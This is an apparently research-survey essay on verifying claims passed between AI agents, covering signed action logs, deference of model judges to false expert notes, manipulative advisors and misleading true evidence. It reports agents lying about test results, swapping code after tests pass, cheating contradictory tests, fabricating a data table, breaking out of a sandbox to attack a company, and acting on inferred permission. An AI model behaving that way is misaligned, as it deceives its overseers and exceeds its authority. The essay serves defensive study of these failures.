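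*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol for attaching signed records of an agent's actions to messages. The name comes from proof-carrying code, where the supplier of an untrusted program includes a proof that it is safe, and the user checks the proof instead of trusting the supplier. In PCM, the "proof" is a signed record, so it is only as reliable as the party that signed it.

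### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

A service called the attesting signer runs outside the agent, preferably on another machine. It holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agent can't edit. For the refund tests, the protocol works as follows:

1. The coding agent asks to run the test command. The signer records the request and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the command and reports the result to the signer over its own connection.
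3. The signer adds the result to the log and marks it as the executor's report.
4. The coding agent writes its message and attaches the log records that support each claim.
5. The signer adds the time and a random number, then signs the whole message, including the attached records. It refuses to sign in another agent's name.
6. The payment agent's software checks the message and the records using public keys it already trusts. It doesn't have to contact the signer.

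In step 5, the signer does not check whether the claims are true, so it will sign a false message. The records and the check in step 6 protect against false messages.

An agent can also run a tool itself and report the outcome. The signer logs that report too, but marks it as the agent's own. Ghosh calls self-reported results T1 and attested results T2. A T1 result is still the agent's testimony, even though it is in a signed log. The signer sets the mark according to which program sent the report, so the coding agent can't change it by writing "T2" in its report.

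PCM uses hashes to show that a record is in the log without sending the whole log. A hash is a short value computed from some data, and any change to the data changes the hash. The signer hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. It signs the root together with the number of records. The coding agent sends its record and the few neighboring hashes that the payment agent needs to recompute the root. If the result matches the signed root, the record is in the log and nobody has altered it.

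An inclusion proof shows that a log contains a particular record. For a log of *n* records, it takes at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, which is 4 for nine records and 20 for a million. It does not show what else the log contains.

### Proven, unproven and failed

The current version, 0.1, covers four types of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved an action, that the agent connected to a certain server, and that the agent wrote certain contents to a file. A fixed rule for each type gives one of three results. A claim is proven if an attested record establishes it. It is unproven if it has no evidence, if its only evidence is the agent's own report, or if the rule can't determine whether a record matches. It fails if it is malformed, if its evidence doesn't pass the cryptographic checks, or if the attached records don't show what was claimed.

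| What the coding agent attaches to "the refund tests passed" | Result |
|---|---|
| The executor's record that this exact command succeeded | Proven |
| Its own report that the command succeeded | Unproven |
| Nothing | Unproven |
| The executor's record that the command failed | Failed |
| A passing record with one character changed | Failed |
| A genuine record of a command written to succeed even if the tests fail | Failed |

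The verifier rejects a message if any claim fails or if it finds another fault, such as an invalid signature. Otherwise, it accepts the message if every claim is proven and returns "accept-unproven" if any claim is not, meaning the receiver should treat the unproven claims as the sender's word.

A dishonest agent with no good record therefore does better by attaching nothing, since its claim is then unproven instead of failed. Ghosh allows this so that an honest agent without a record doesn't look like a liar. Much of the protection then depends on what the receiver does with unproven claims, which is the quantity *u* in the acceptance model above. The payment agent's operator can settle this beforehand by listing the claims that every refund request needs in the request format. In strict mode, the verifier rejects a request unless all of them are proven.

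Alice's approval needs a more careful rule, because an agent chooses the labels for its own actions. The coding agent could label a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve reading the file, and then cite her approval as proof that she approved the refund. Under an early draft of PCM, that claim would have counted as proven. The current rule requires three linked records: the action the agent proposed, the signer's request for approval, and Alice's answer. An optional check confirms that she approved this particular refund, since a genuine approval of $5 could otherwise accompany a request for $50.

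Alice can also approve a limited authority, called a grant, in advance. In Ghosh's example, she allows refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. A request for $120 passes and a request for $500 fails, however well the coding agent argues for it, because a program compares the numbers. If the agent hands the grant on to another agent, it can tighten the limits but not loosen them. The limits apply to each request, not to the total, so the payment agent still has to check that order 81 hasn't already been refunded.

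### How many lies got through

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real runs of the software, which ran test suites, fetched pages from a local server, wrote files and collected approvals. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, edited records, repeated messages and widened grants. The labels were based on what had happened in the runs, so the label for a claim about tests, for example, depended on the latest test result.

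The verifier rejected 626 lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Of the 76, 36 had only the agent's own report as evidence, and the verifier couldn't decide the other 40. Two of the four hypotheses that Ghosh had set beforehand failed:

| Hypothesis | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts no lies | It accepted 10 of 712 | No |
| At least 99% of honest claims with attested evidence are proven | 76 of 78, or 97.4% | No |
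| Every claim with only self-reported evidence is unproven | 72 of 72 | Yes |
| Two separately written verifiers agree | 926 of 926 | Yes |

The two honest claims that the verifier rejected were about web pages that didn't exist. The agent had reached the server and received a "not found" reply, but the log recorded only that the call hadn't succeeded.

The low acceptance rate of 10 in 712, or 1.4%, depends on the mix of lies tested. The verifier accepted all ten lies that cited real evidence that later events had made out of date, and it accepted no others. If Ghosh had included a hundred lies of that kind, the verifier would presumably have accepted them all. As in the acceptance model, a persuader that can choose its lie does far better than the average.

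The figure also doesn't measure how PCM handles lies its designer hadn't seen. In the first run, the verifier accepted 23 of 687 lies. Six cited an approval for a smaller refund or a different action, and seven exploited an unusual way of writing a server's address. Ghosh then changed the rules to stop these 13, added messages to test the changes and ran the benchmark again to get the final result.

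Ghosh also wrote the protocol and the benchmark's list of lies. Someone trying to break PCM might have included other deceptions, such as truthfully reporting that empty tests pass. The hypotheses were in a dated planning note with no public timestamp, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written.

For comparison, Ghosh modelled what receivers could check under six deployed protocols, using the published specifications rather than running the protocols' own software. Depending on the protocol, the modelled receivers accepted between 504 and 712 lies. The table shows four of these protocols and four other cases, which range from no checks to all of PCM's checks.

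| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as with plain messages in Google's Agent2Agent protocol | 712 |
| A signed profile of the sending agent | 712 |
| The sender's signature on each request, with a check for repeats | 682 |
| Only the PCM signer's signature on the message | 643 |
| Receipts showing that the evidence is in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed authorizations for payments (AP2) | 504 |
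| The request signature, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 |
| All of PCM's checks | 10 |

This doesn't show that PCM is the best of these designs for every purpose. AP2 checks whether someone authorized a payment, so it did not apply to the 450 lies about tests, servers and files. The SCITT result is more informative because SCITT, like PCM, puts evidence in a signed log. But SCITT has no rule about which record supports which claim, so a genuine record of one event can accompany a false claim about another.

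The benchmark ends when the verifier returns its verdict, so it doesn't test how a language model would act on that verdict. The verifier itself is ordinary code, which persuasive wording can't influence. If a payment agent acted on every unproven claim as well as every accepted one, 86 of the 712 lies (12%) would succeed. An agent might do this, since the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates at first ignored the labels on quotations. Ghosh recommends that software verify each message before the model reads it, drop rejected messages, and label every remaining claim as either proven or the sender's word.

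### When good evidence goes stale

The ten accepted lies all cited genuine records that were out of date. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the test suite had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited what it had first written to a file and had since overwritten.

A coding agent could cause this deliberately. It could write a correct refund function, let the executor test it, and then replace the function. The payment agent would receive a proven claim about code that is no longer in use. The inclusion proof doesn't help, because the coding agent chooses which records to attach and can leave out the later ones. For the same reason, it can cite the passing runs of an unreliable test and omit the failures.

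Ghosh suggests three checks that a receiver can make now. The receiver can refuse evidence older than a few seconds or minutes, though the coding agent could still change the code within that time. It can refuse evidence from before the last change, if it knows when that change happened. For a file, it can hash its own copy and compare the result with the claim, which rules out a later change.

A later version of PCM may go further. In one proposal, the executor would copy a named version of the code into a fresh folder that the agent can't edit, run the tests there and record the version's identifier. The payment agent could then check that identifier against the version about to go live. In another proposal, the signer would note the latest record of the agent's session when it signs a message, and the agent would have to disclose every record between the test and that point. This would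 reveal failures after the run that the agent cites, but not failed attempts before it. Each additional record would take about 1 kilobyte (KB).

PCM also has no way to revoke a grant, so if Alice changes her mind about an approval, the grant stays valid until it expires. The signer limits grants to 24 hours.

### Other ways to record what happened

Three other designs from 2026 use records for similar purposes but differ in who makes the record, who can check it and how it relates to the claim.

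In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs an agent's tools creates a receipt for each call. The receipt includes the number of results, key facts such as a sender's name, and hashes of the input and output. The model cites a receipt for each claim, and a program checks the claim against the receipt. If an email search returned three messages and the model reports five, the program flags the claim.

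The software signs receipts with HMAC, a method that here uses a secret key the model never sees. The same key both makes and checks a signature, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. That is acceptable when one company runs the tools and checks the claims. It works badly when a payment agent at another company has to check the receipts, because that agent would need the coding company's secret key.

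In tests on responses with deliberately inserted errors, Basu's system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. Basu reports 91% detection across six types of error, but the six rates average 87%, and the two figures should match because each type appears equally often. The system also asks the model to label its inferences. A dishonest model could label an inference as a tool result, although the program would still catch a call with no receipt.

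In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes a standard format for claims that outside auditors can recheck later. The format distinguishes measurements, inferences, analogies and citations, and each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". For a measurement, the check fetches the source and compares the recorded value with it. For a citation, it looks for the quoted passage. An inference can be harder to check, since a model may have to judge it and no record shows whether it is correct.

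Every verified or rejected claim carries a signature and a hash of its source, but Kadaboina doesn't specify whose key must sign it. If the coding agent can sign its own record, the signature adds little. The hash shows whether a source has changed since the agent retrieved it, but not whether the source was genuine. Kadaboina acknowledges that the format does not stop an attacker from inventing a source at an address it controls. The coding agent could therefore set up a fake test server and cite it.

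No experiment has measured how many lies Pramāṇa stops. Its small pilot tested language models as code reviewers, the approach that Kadaboina wants to replace. One panel of three models flagged 5% of the reference solutions as defective in one set of problems and 42% in another. The second rate was higher partly because some of those solutions did have hidden defects.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the link between record and claim. An agent's citation and action log may both be real even though the citation belongs to a different claim or an earlier run. The paper's software records exactly where the claim appears in the agent's answer. It computes one hash from the claim, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps the agent took. If someone moves the passage to another claim, the hash no longer matches.

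This detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. When the attack moved a claim, checking the citation and the log separately detected 18% of cases, adding a shared run number raised that to 23%, and the combined hash detected 99%.

A matching hash doesn't mean the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues use a separate test for that, and their simplest version passes a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the passage. Like the overlap rule for search results above, this version can pass a source that contradicts the claim. It accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. On 384 human-labelled pairs, it accepted 32% of unsupported claims, while a stricter test that also looks for contradictions accepted 7%.

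| Design | Who makes the record | Who can check it | What ties it to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | A signer outside the agent | Anyone who trusts the signer's public key | A fixed rule for each of four claim types |
| Basu | The software that runs the tools | Only holders of the secret key | A cited receipt, with its counts and facts |
| Kadaboina | Not specified | Anyone with access to the source | A check for each claim type |
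| Hu and colleagues | Trusted software that runs and records the agent | Anyone with the saved records and sources | One hash over claim, passage and actions |

PCM fits best for messages between agents at different companies, because the receiver can check a message without a shared secret and PCM's rules connect each claim to a particular kind of record. But it covers only a few types of claim. For example, it can establish that Alice approved a refund, but it has no rule for a claim that the refund policy permits one. Hu and colleagues' method could tie that claim to a passage in the policy, but someone would still have to judge what the passage means.

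### What the receiver has to trust

PCM moves trust from the coding agent to the signer. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log records. Outside witnesses can limit the damage by also signing the log's root, which makes it hard to show different histories to different receivers. The witnesses don't sign messages or grants, so a thief could still forge those. If the receiver learns of the theft, it has to stop trusting the key, and honest agents have to get new signatures.

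The executors need protection too, because the verifier identifies a tool only by its recorded name. If an executor broke the protocol by logging a successful web request under the command-line tool's name, the request could look like a passed test.

PCM also assumes that nobody can answer the signer in Alice's name. Even if that holds, a persuader can try to convince Alice herself. If it succeeds, the log will contain a genuine approval of a refund she should have refused. The signer therefore has to show her the exact amount and order, so she isn't relying on the coding agent's description.

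### Size, delay and lost messages

A PCM message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 KB, which is 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without evidence. A message with three claims is about 11.7 KB, or around 3,000 tokens if a model had to read it, but only the verifier needs the records. Verification takes about a millisecond. The sender has to wait about a second after an action for its evidence to be ready, because the signer updates the signed root at most once a second.

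The other designs are also fast when they only compare records. Basu's check adds less than 15 milliseconds per response. Hu and colleagues verify a receipt in about half a millisecond, but rerunning the whole task to see whether it produces the same steps takes about 17 seconds.

These delays hardly matter for a refund. Setting up the signer and executors is probably the larger burden, since every action that might later need proof has to go through them. The receiver also learns details that the sender might want to keep private, including the name of the person who approved a request. PCM hides the details of other actions unless the sender chooses to reveal them.

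Strict rules also cause the verifier to reject some true messages from honest agents. The benchmark included 35 true messages with addresses, file names or numbers in unusual but legitimate formats. The verifier accepted 5, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18. In several of those cases the agent could rewrite the message in the standard form and send it again, so the verifier should indicate which part to change.

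## Whether receivers follow the evidence they have

Most of the models that Wang and Mannby tested kept their correct answers while they could see a short source text that stated the answer outright. But a receiver is much easier to persuade when it has to collect evidence from a long record of work and then decide what that evidence shows.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had concluded from its instructions that it should not exploit Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as authorization and ran the code, although its instructions had not changed.

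### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured this kind of deference under controlled conditions. Four language models judged other agents' work, and each could read the full record of an agent's actions, run code, query databases and inspect files. The tasks came from five datasets covering databases, file organization, web research, terminal commands and software fixes, with about 980 items per judge.

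Each judge first decided three times whether the agent had completed its task, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence to the judge's instructions claiming, without giving reasons, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The judge then decided three more times. The datasets' checking programs supplied the right answers, so the researchers could tell when the added sentence turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, which they call a harmful flip.

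| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" fits Opus across all datasets. Rates for individual combinations of judge and dataset ranged from 3%, for Sonnet on software fixes, to 77%, for Qwen on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts). Sonnet's steadiness may partly reflect a preference for its own work, since it also produced the work in two of the datasets.

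The last column assumes that the note contradicts every verdict, right or wrong. An attacker that could target only the correct verdicts would reduce accuracy further. Opus would go from the most accurate judge to the least accurate, at 47.0%, while Sonnet would still be 66.8% accurate.

All four judges followed the note more often when it was right, so they weren't simply obeying it. But this may not mean they could spot false notes. A judge that gets an item wrong was probably less confident about it to begin with, and so easier to sway in either direction.

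### Deferring, inventing and stopping early

To find out how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each flipped run with the same judge's run without the note. The panel assigned every harmful flip to one of three types.

In over-trust, the judge reaches the correct conclusion and then overrides it. One agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed this and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran much the same queries and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the work because it chose to "defer to the expert's judgment."

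A judge hallucinates when it invents support for the note. For example, one judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files correctly, then failed the work because it assumed the real check would look in a different directory, which was not part of the task.

Under-investigation means that the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right. In one case, an agent that was supposed to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees made up a table of 12 and analyzed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the real records, and rated the work 25% complete. After reading a note that praised the work, the judge made only 11 tool calls, never looked at the real table, and rated the work 95% complete.

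Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. The two open-weight judges' errors were more evenly divided among the three types. Three people also labelled 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's answers. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination.

The panel had labelled 26 of those 97 flips as hallucination, while the people labelled only 9 that way. The people were judging verdicts of plain success or failure and found little fabrication, which casts doubt on one of the paper's secondary findings, that judges fabricate most in such verdicts. The main finding holds up better. In most of these errors, the judge already had the evidence it needed.

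The two Claude judges also made more harmful flips when they took more steps. The correlation was +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet, but −0.12 for Qwen and −0.27 for GPT-OSS. The negative correlations for the open-weight judges fit the idea that more checking protects against a false claim. The Claude results don't establish that checking does harm, because nobody assigned the number of steps, and hard cases probably need more steps and leave more room for doubt. A judge may also keep checking because its findings contradict the note, as the one with the 200 records did. Still, telling a judge to look harder would do little if it has already found the answer.

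### Wording, source and place

In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues varied the note one feature at a time. Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed work and marked which errors from a fixed list were present. The note claimed that the listed errors were present. The effect in the table is the share of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet marked after reading the note, so 100% would mean it now marked everything on the list.

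| Feature | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| Wording | Mentions that someone flagged them and asks the judge to verify | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| Source | None named | 62% |
| Source | Automated checker | 54% |
| Source | Another model acting as a judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| Certainty | "Possibly" | 22% |
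| Place | The judge's standing instructions | 77% |
| Place | A user message at the end | 66% |
| Place | One message inside the record of the work | 43% |

These figures measure how much the note influenced Sonnet, not how often it made Sonnet wrong, since some of the added errors may have been real. Even so, software that runs a group of agents should keep a peer's claims out of the receiver's standing instructions, where they have the most influence. It could also reword "the refund tests passed" as "check whether the refund tests passed" before the payment agent reads it. The large gap between stating and asking suggests that the rewording would help, although the experiment did not test it as a defense.

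On four of the five datasets, a note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success, for example 53% against 14% on web research. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) found a similar imbalance in an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which peer disagreement moved from yes to no more easily than from no to yes, except on values and opinions.

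Software fixes were the exception among Brown and colleagues' datasets. False claims of success overturned 36% of correct verdicts there, while false claims of failure overturned 21%. The researchers suspect that the passing tests already in those records made claims of success easier to believe. This case most resembles the coding agent's message, which also claims success and comes with passing tests.

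These results don't measure persuasion by a peer. The note was a fixed sentence that the researchers used to diagnose bias. It offered no argument, couldn't reply to what the judge found, and usually appeared in the most influential position. A real persuader would have less authority in most systems but could adapt its case to the evidence. Still, even a note from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts.

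### What the defenses cost

Brown and colleagues tried four defenses with Sonnet. The table shows how often the note changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and how often it changed a wrong verdict to a correct one.

| Defense | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Written advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
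| Checklist that demands a cited observation for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second model pass that reviews failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The starting rates differ from Sonnet's in the earlier table (11% and 33%), so the changes are more informative than the rates themselves. The one-line warning worked best, but whoever wrote it knew what kind of note the judge would face. A defender who doesn't know the attack would probably do worse.

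The checklist is the defense most like an evidence rule, and it did surprisingly badly. Suppose a judge is right on 75 of 100 items and the note contradicts it every time. Without a defense, the note makes about 14 correct verdicts wrong and about 8 wrong verdicts right, a net loss of 6 correct verdicts. With the checklist, the net loss is about 7, because it prevents more corrections than errors. With the warning, the net loss is about 1. Requiring a judge to cite evidence doesn't help much if it can cite the same evidence for either verdict.

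Some of the lost corrections were not worth keeping. Across the four judges, 29% of the corrections were luck, because the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right. In 33%, the note led the judge to run a decisive check that it had skipped before, and a good defense would keep corrections of this kind. For example, one judge had been unable to open a web page and had assumed that the agent's claim about it was true. After a note called the work incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the claim was false.

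### Following advice that looks bad

Robinson and colleagues studied agents that had to act, rather than judges assessing finished work. The October 2026 revision of their paper covers six recent models. In each of 24 tasks, the agent had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, pick the best of several sales listings without falling for a scam, or choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and advised the agent on every decision, with a hidden goal of either helping or doing harm.

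Harmful advice lowered the average success rate from about 71% to 31%, and helpful advice raised it to 91%. Skill at the task offered little protection against harmful advice. Across models and tasks, success without advice had no clear relation to success under harmful advice. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 percentage points on the websites but only 10 on the code changes.

In a variant of the experiment, Robinson and colleagues asked each model to rate the advised action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The average was −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, so the models could usually tell the two apart. The researchers conclude that the models fail because they trust advice naively, not because they can't evaluate it. That is plausible, but the averages don't show that a model followed the same advice it rated as bad. Asking for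 a rating may also prompt an evaluation that the model would otherwise skip.

Their defense, called a vigilance harness, forces that evaluation. It makes three separate queries, so that the advisor's wording can't influence the decision:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. Another rates that action as *v*, from −1 to 1, without seeing the advice.
3. A third chooses the agent's own action, also without seeing the advice.

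A formula then compares *τ*, the agent's usual success rate on the task, with *λ*, the current estimate of how useful the advisor is. If the two actions differ, the harness follows the advisor only when *λ* is greater than *τ*. Each rating moves *λ* up or down. With the researchers' settings, and with *λ* starting at 0.5, a first positive rating raises it to

λ = 0.5 + v²/4

If *τ* is 0.7, the harness accepts advice that differs from the agent's own choice only when the rating exceeds 0.89. Helpful advice has an average rating of 0.54, which gives a *λ* of only 0.57. In a task with a single decision, the harness will therefore reject most good advice as well as nearly all bad advice. Results calculated here from the paper's averages show this pattern.

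| Defense | Success with harmful advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Prompt warning that the advice may be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

Without any advice, the agents succeeded 71% of the time. The harness brings them back to roughly that level in both cases, so it protects them mainly by making the advisor irrelevant. It keeps only about 3 of the 20 points gained from good advice, although the paper's summary says it preserves that benefit. That may be a reasonable tradeoff when the agent is already good at the task, but it would be a bad one for the payment agent, which can't tell on its own whether Alice approved a refund. The agents in these tasks also couldn't run the code or ask for proof, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat advice that came with evidence.

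### The agent that does not move

An agent can also dominate a discussion just by keeping its position. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss over 12 turns which of two texts was better. One agent was labeled "General Public" and the other had one of nine titles, such as Judge, Mentor or Expert. Both agents were copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose questions without a correct answer so that agreement would reflect influence rather than discovery of the truth.

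The member of the public usually moved toward the titled agent's view by the fourth turn, and further discussion changed little. With DeepSeek R1, agreement with the Expert rose from 91.7% to 100% on one dataset. Titles based on expertise or respect had more effect than those based on formal position. A titled agent that took a neutral position did not have this influence.

Choi and colleagues then kept the text of a conversation fixed and changed only the second speaker's label. On one dataset, GPT-4o's initial verdicts for the two speakers agreed in 91.3% of cases when both were labeled members of the public, but in 53.8% when the second was labeled a Judge. The researchers infer that the title mainly makes its holder less willing to adopt the other agent's view, and that the untitled agent then gives way because it is more flexible. A developer who calls one agent "Expert" to improve its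 work may therefore also make it harder to correct. Because the questions had no right answers, the study can't show how a title's influence compares with that of evidence.

### Refusing correct persuasion

A receiver that never changes its answer would pass any test made up only of false claims. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed that such a test can be misleading. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and by how many right answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using examples of resisting false claims, examples of accepting true ones, or an equal mix of the two. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

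| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 55% | 62% |
| Resist only | 15% | 51% | 14% |
| Accept only | 86% | 42% | 66% |
| Balanced | 23% | 80% | 69% |

The model trained only to resist has the best result in the first column, but the last column shows that it became almost impossible to correct. It also kept slightly fewer correct answers than the untrained model, perhaps because in some training runs it learned to refuse questions altogether.

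Balanced training also made pairs of models less sensitive to which model answered first. When an untrained 70-billion-parameter model answered before an 8-billion-parameter one, the weaker model often lowered the stronger one's performance. After balanced training, the stronger model usually raised the weaker one's performance in either order.

But the training did not teach the model to look for evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of a balanced model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Relying on these probabilities works for trivia, where the answer a model rates as likely is often correct, but it doesn't help with a private fact such as Alice's approval.

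Models have become more resistant since then. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that several models were markedly harder to persuade when they reasoned at length before answering, and it recommends such reasoning as a safeguard. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), stronger models gave up their first position much less often than weaker ones, even when everyone else disagreed. On moral questions, the models resisted views far from their own, although that distance doesn't show that the views were wrong. This resistance disappeared on factual questions.

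### A model that weighs the evidence, or code that goes first

Prompts and training are meant to improve the receiver's judgment, which suits some questions. Others are better suited to ordinary code that applies the check before the model reads the message, so that the receiver doesn't make the decision.

| Question for the payment agent | Code | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests pass on this version? | Yes, from an attested record that names the version | Yes, but an argument can sway it |
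| Did Alice approve $120 for order 81? | Yes, by comparing the amount and the order | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Does the refund policy cover a gift? | Only if someone has written a rule for gifts | Usually, by reading the policy |
| Does the new code solve the problem or only satisfy the tests? | Only for tricks that a rule describes | Often |
| Will the coding agent misuse its authority? | No | At best a guess |

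Ghosh states that Proof-Carrying Messages do not try to establish the sender's intentions. A compromised agent can still request anything its grants allow, so the grants have to be narrow enough to limit the damage.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) provides the closest measured comparison of the two designs. Coding agents worked on tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions, so the agents could pass only by cheating. A model judge caught all 55 cheats, while coded rules caught 27. Each wrongly flagged about 2% of 202 honest solutions. The rules mostly missed solutions that made a special case for the bad test without copying a value from it.

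This shows that code misses what nobody wrote a rule for, but it is weak evidence about persuasion, because no one argued with the judge and the cheats were easy to see. When the researchers asked for a final report, the agent admitted the trick in all 55 cases, which a persuader would not do. A judge also needs an accurate record. In a scripted demonstration, one edit to a log on the agent's side hid two actions from a simple keyword check that stood in for a judge. The signed log outside the agent's reach still contained both.

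Several designs from 2026 combine code checks with a model's judgment. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code decides what the tool records can settle, and a separate model answers narrow questions, such as whether the user asked for an action. *Reveree* (2026), a system for evaluating agents that reverse-engineer software, uses a model only where code can't decide. It also hides from the model whether the agent succeeded, so the model can't reason backward from the outcome. Hiding an expert's verdict would similarly have removed the cause of the harmful flips that Brown and colleagues reported, but it would also have removed the useful corrections.

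Code can also catch a judge that makes up evidence. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), one judge made up quotations for most of the attacks it reported as successful. The researchers' software now discards a verdict of success unless at least one of its quotations appears in the record. The system in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (2026) withholds the reasoning behind an earlier opinion so that the checker doesn't just agree with it. According to the paper, the evidence must also be independent of the answer under review, or the checker will only reread the answer and agree.

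These measures don't prevent over-trust, where the judge has real evidence and decides against it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a mechanical rejection should always override a model's approval. In the refund example, the payment software would not release money without an attested test result and approval, whatever the payment agent had concluded. The model could still stop a payment that passed every coded check. However, a badly written rule would also override a model that is right, as with the true messages that PCM rejected over an unusual number format.

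None of these studies gave the same receiver the same messages under both designs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) sets 174 coded rules beside several model judges, but applies them to actions that agents propose, not to claims from peers. Brown and colleagues' data can't provide the comparison either, because the datasets' checking programs defined the right answers and so would score 100% by construction. A fair comparison would need true and false claims, including some that the coded rules don't cover, and a persuader that is told which design it faces.

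## True evidence that supports a false conclusion

A message can lead its receiver to a false conclusion even if every statement in it passes its check. Suppose the coding agent sends two entries from an attested log. Alice opened the refund request for order 81 at 2:00, and the request's status changed to "ready" at 2:05. Both entries are genuine and current. The payment agent may conclude that Alice approved the refund, although the coding agent never claimed that she did and "ready" only means that the customer's bank details are complete.

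*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. A model read seven posts that placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene early in the attack and later reported his death. It then accepted the claim that he was the first victim. According to *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, the attackers had killed journalists inside the building before they killed him.

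| Statement | Do the posts establish it? |
|---|---|
| Merabet was at the scene early in the attack | Yes |
| Merabet died | Yes |
| Nobody died before Merabet | No |
| Merabet was the first victim | No, because it depends on the statement above |

The model supplied the third line itself. A persuader can choose which true facts a receiver sees, as a person might flip a coin ten times and show only the heads. It can also arrange those facts so that the receiver assumes a connection between them.

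Automatic fact-checkers that split a text into single claims can miss a false story built from true claims. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a test that uses TV transcripts and books to create such texts.

An agent can also act on a wrong inference. Hu and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of an authorized security exercise. The company's name resembled the fictional target's, and the agent could reach the company's systems from the exercise network, but neither fact gave the agent permission.

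### How often models accepted the rumors

Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumor targets from Twitter. The rumors were about six events: the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, the Sydney café siege, the protests in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the Germanwings crash and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view.

For each rumor, three GPT-4.1-mini agents prepared a series of posts from material that the dataset labels as true or as ordinary reporting. One agent drafted an account that made the rumor seem plausible, and another split the account into posts and ordered them. The third checked the facts against the sources and requested revisions. No post was allowed to present the rumor as an established fact.

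Each tested model first read the posts without seeing the rumor and reported what it thought had happened. It then saw the rumor and judged whether the posts supported it. Overall acceptance exceeded 65% in 12 of the 14 models and ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. None of the 14 was a frontier model from 2026, so current models may do better.

The posts themselves clearly made a difference. In a separate test with three small models, acceptance was between 57% and 89% with the posts and at most 5.5% when the models got the same kind of question without them.

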